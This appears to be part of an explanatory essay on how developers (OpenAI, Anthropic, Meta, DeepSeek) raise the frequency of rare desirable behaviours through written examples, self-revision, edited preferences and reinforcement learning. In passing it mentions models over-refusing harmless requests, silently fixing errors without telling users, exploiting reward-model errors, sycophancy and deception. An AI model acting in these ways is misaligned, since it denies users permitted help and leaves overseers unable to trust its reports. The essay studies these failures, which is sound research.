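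None of these experiments took a socially desirable behaviour that a model showed once in many thousands of replies, made it common with an instruction or example, and then measured how much of it remained. A developer could run that test on corrections by planting wrong figures in some conversations and using correct figures in others. The conversations with correct figures are essential because a model trained on many corrections may start correcting things that aren't wrong.

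Suppose one conversation in ten contains an error, and the trained model corrects half of the errors but also wrongly changes 5 percent of the correct figures. In 1,000 conversations with one figure each, it would make 50 good corrections and 45 false ones, so users would have little reason to trust its corrections. Training pairs from error-free conversations, with the plain schedule labelled as better, would give the model direct evidence about when to leave a figure alone.

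## What developers report doing

Developers of deployed models have seldom relied on sampling alone to produce the behaviour they want. They have paid people to write examples, asked models to rewrite their own answers, and let labellers edit responses by hand. Developers describe these steps in their reports but rarely state how often the model produced the behaviour beforehand, so the reports are weaker evidence of what sampling alone would have achieved.

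### Answers written by people

When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, it lacked suitable prompts and answers. Customers rarely gave instructions to the original GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, so labellers wrote the first instructions themselves, along with answers for the model to imitate. Most of the responses they later ranked came from models trained on these answers. The labellers' answers therefore affected both the responses available for ranking and the starting point for reinforcement learning.

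According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time. That fell to 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt. Under the usual model of preferences, the prompt alone closed about half the reward gap between the two models. GPT-3 could therefore follow instructions much better than it did by default, and training partly brought out an ability it already had. The model trained only on written answers ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and the finished model.

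The choice of examples mattered more than their number. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks. Labellers rated these models slightly below the one trained on written answers to about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI attributes this to the public collections consisting largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests.

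The finished model still made mistakes. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered theories. OpenAI suspects that too few training prompts contained a false premise. The model also hedged on simple questions, and OpenAI suspects that this came from telling labellers to reward humility. Audits of other datasets found a slight preference against uncertainty, which instructions to labellers can apparently outweigh.

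Models can learn some behaviours from few demonstrations. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code. OpenAI illustrated this with selected prompts and did not measure it systematically. In the code example, GPT-3 already answered the question about half the time, so the behaviour was not rare before fine-tuning.

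### Answers the model rewrites

Anthropic wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain its objections. Its earlier model, trained on human preferences, often gave evasive stock replies instead. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, acknowledge that labellers had rewarded such replies, so more sampling under the old labels would probably not have helped. They replaced human labels about harm with written principles and added a stage before reinforcement learning:

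1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that people or another model wrote to provoke a harmful response.
2. The model receives one of 16 principles and criticises its answer.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the harm. The second and third steps then repeat with other principles, for four revisions in all.
4. A pre-trained model learns to give the revised answers to the original prompt, without seeing the criticism.

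In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises its answer, mentioning privacy and the law, and revises it to advise against the plan.

Bai and colleagues write that the main purpose of this stage is to change the model's responses easily, "to reduce the need for exploration" and shorten reinforcement learning. So at least one major developer designed part of its training to address the problem that a judge can't reward a behaviour until the model produces it. The stage used about 183,000 harmful prompts and 730,000 revisions, plus about 270,000 ordinary helpful responses to preserve helpfulness.

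The revised answers also determined which responses were available for later comparison. Anthropic sampled new pairs of responses from the model fine-tuned on those answers and had another model choose the less harmful response in each pair. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the model fine-tuned on rewritten responses more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than one trained on human harm labels. Reinforcement learning then made it more harmless than either. Rewriting therefore provided a better starting point, but much of the improvement came during reinforcement learning.

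The comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning depended on that starting point. The runs with AI labels began from the fine-tuned model and those with human labels began from a pre-trained one, so the runs differed in both starting point and labels. The crowdworkers also had new instructions to prefer explanations to evasion, which put the model trained on the older labels at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues describe the original answers as typically harmful but don't estimate how often the model would have declined and explained why on its own.

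Bai and colleagues tested some details of the rewriting. A reward model's harmlessness scores rose with each revision, but its helpfulness scores fell. In large models, asking for a revision without first asking for criticism worked nearly as well. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores. They expected it to make answers more varied and so help exploration, but they did not measure that variety.

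Principles about harm would probably not change a payment schedule that is tidy but uses the wrong day count. To teach the model to mention the mistake, a developer would need a principle about checking earlier answers.

### Responses that labellers edit

Meta let labellers improve on the available responses when it collected preference data for Llama 3. Two different models each wrote a response to a prompt, and a labeller chose between them. The labeller could then edit the preferred response or tell the model how to improve it (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). This produced a ranking of the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third, which Meta used to train its reward model.

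If neither model's response mentions the wrong day count, a labeller who notices it can add the correction. The edited response then ranks above both originals, which gives two labels in favour of correcting. Twenty such edits would supply 40 labels. That equals the expected net total from 50,000 ordinary pairs when corrections have a probability of one in a thousand and 70 percent of labellers prefer them. The number of labels from editing depends only on whether labellers notice and fix the error, not on the starting probability.

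Meta says only that a portion of its preference data includes edited responses. The ablation it mentions alongside them tests a way of packing several responses into one training example, so it doesn't measure what the edits contributed.

Other parts of the recipe affect how often a correction could reach training. The preference dialogues averaged 3.8 turns, and labellers compared responses at every turn, so a correction had many more chances to appear than in InstructGPT's mostly single-turn data. For supervised fine-tuning, Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt and kept the one its reward model scored highest. If one response in a thousand contained a correction, a set of 30 samples would include one about 3 percent of the time. In later rounds, Meta added system prompts to steer these samples towards a desired tone, style or format. Developers could use similar prompts to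 request corrections.

Meta found that its early data was too apologetic, so it looked for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and balanced how often they appeared. This kind of cleaning could remove honest admissions of error along with empty apologies, unless somebody checks what each apology is for.

### Reflection without examples

A useful behaviour can also become common without anyone supplying examples. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model, without supervised fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward as a check of the final answer plus a check that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Neither check specifically rewarded reflection or verification.

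During training, the model's responses became longer, and it increasingly reviewed its work and tried other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" during reflection rose suddenly. In a published example, the model stops partway through solving an algebra problem to go back over its solution step by step. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the training run.

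The starting success rate made this kind of learning possible. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question. If the model had solved every training problem 15.6 percent of the time, 93 percent of these groups would have contained at least one correct answer. The model could therefore earn rewards before it learned to reflect, and reflection could spread if responses that included it were right more often.

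The model also wrote far more responses than an ordinary preference dataset contains, about 5.3 million (512 per step for 10,400 steps). Even a behaviour that stayed at one in a million responses would have appeared about five times. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that the problems used in training came from unknown sources, so outsiders can't easily work out how often the starting model would have reflected on them.

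This result is encouraging for self-correction within a model's reasoning, but it does not directly apply to the wrong day count. An automatic check on the payment schedule would give full reward to any schedule based on 45 days, even if the reply didn't mention that the earlier figure was wrong. Reinforcement learning could then teach the model to fix its mistakes without telling the user. The model would learn to tell the user only if it were rewarded for doing so.

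### Examples added for readability

Before applying reinforcement learning to its main model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of examples with a more conversational style of thinking, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives a different reason, that the examples prevented instability early in training. Neither reason is a failure of reinforcement learning to find good reasoning, so the use of examples is not evidence that the model couldn't have found that reasoning by sampling.

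DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language because people find such text easier to read, even though this slightly reduced performance in tests. So even when a model learns to solve problems through reinforcement learning, people may want something that checking its answers doesn't reward.

The first reinforcement learning stage for R1 used much looser clipping than the *DAPO* system. DeepSeek let a token's probability rise elevenfold per round, so an opening token that starts at 0.001 could pass one half in three rounds, instead of the 35 needed under a 20 percent limit. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a lower limit cuts off the gradients for many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable.

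After another round of supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek ran a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. It included general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on the preference reward risked teaching the model to exploit the reward model's errors. If each step still used 512 responses, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 responses. If 0.84 percent of prompts called for a correction, as in the earlier estimate for InstructGPT, and the model made one in 1 of every 1,000 replies to those prompts, the 400 steps would contain about two corrections. DeepSeek could sample millions of answers to problems that can be checked automatically, but it had good reason to sample far fewer where it relied on learned preferences.

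DeepSeek also filtered the preference data for that phase, keeping only response pairs with a clear average difference across four comparisons by DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3 detected the wrong day count in only some of those comparisons, a pair containing a correction could be dropped.

### Training data designed by AI agents

By 2026, AI agents were designing some of these interventions. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) present an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) ran a larger study at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate monitor rejected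 methods that used data from stronger models or from the benchmarks.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Of these, 94 percent used templates or other data produced by a program, 88 percent used public datasets and 74 percent used the target model's own responses. For example, one method for reducing sycophancy uses two system prompts to change what the target model writes. The model first answers a question, and a template adds a user's objection. The model then replies twice, once under a system prompt telling it to keep to its answer and once under a prompt telling it to give in. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first reply, without either system prompt. Every pair contains this contrast as long as the model follows both prompts.

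Chen and colleagues tested the best methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen and in simulated conversations, and the improvements largely carried over. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while researchers' ideas closed 20 percent. The comparison favours the agents because their figure was the best of many attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

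The study provides little evidence about very rare behaviours. Chen and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which the target model scored below 5 percent, because a score that low might mean the model lacked the ability altogether. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the cases where a shortage of samples would matter most.

They also tested whether better data was enough. On sycophancy, they let the agents search under different restrictions, and the table shows the results. Self-distillation here means keeping the model's output probabilities close to those of a frozen copy.

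| Methods the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same with self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

Letting the agents construct examples did not help when they could only train by imitation. The training objective made much more difference. Each row comes from a single search on one 2-billion-parameter model, so the small difference between the first two rows may be due to chance.

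Changing only the data achieved more in a test on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 could create training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 but could not change the training method. After training on Sonnet 5's best dataset, about 2,400 examples from templates and public sources, the model scored 65 percent on an audit of ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But the early version had already received some supervised training on alignment, and Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to select the dataset from more than 50 attempts. The score also combines many behaviours, so it doesn't show whether any of them started out rare.

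A related experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model shows the risk of teaching a good behaviour too broadly. One method closed 73.7 percent of the gap on concealing uncertainty, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model began refusing too many harmless requests. The best acceptable method closed 42.5 percent.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents need a benchmark to work towards, and that one may not exist for new or very rare failures. Desirable behaviours that nobody has thought to measure have the same problem.

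### Effects that nobody separated

Each of these developers changed several things between the starting and finished models. OpenAI added written answers, rankings and reinforcement learning. Anthropic changed the first responses and the source of the labels. Meta repeated its whole procedure six times with new models and new data. A better final model therefore does not show which change was responsible, or whether more sampling would eventually have produced the same result.

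Developers themselves may not know what caused a model's behaviour. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that it could not identify a single root cause. It found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common across successive production models. It suggests that updated training environments may explain the improvement. It also says that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

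Developers also choose what to publish. They report some failures. For example, Meta found that training its largest model on data the model had generated did not help with programming until Meta added feedback from running the code. But developers may leave out behaviours they tried and failed to teach, as well as behaviours that became common without special effort.

These reports would be better evidence about the sampling hypothesis if developers published how often a behaviour occurred before and after each stage of training, and the results of a second run without the added examples.
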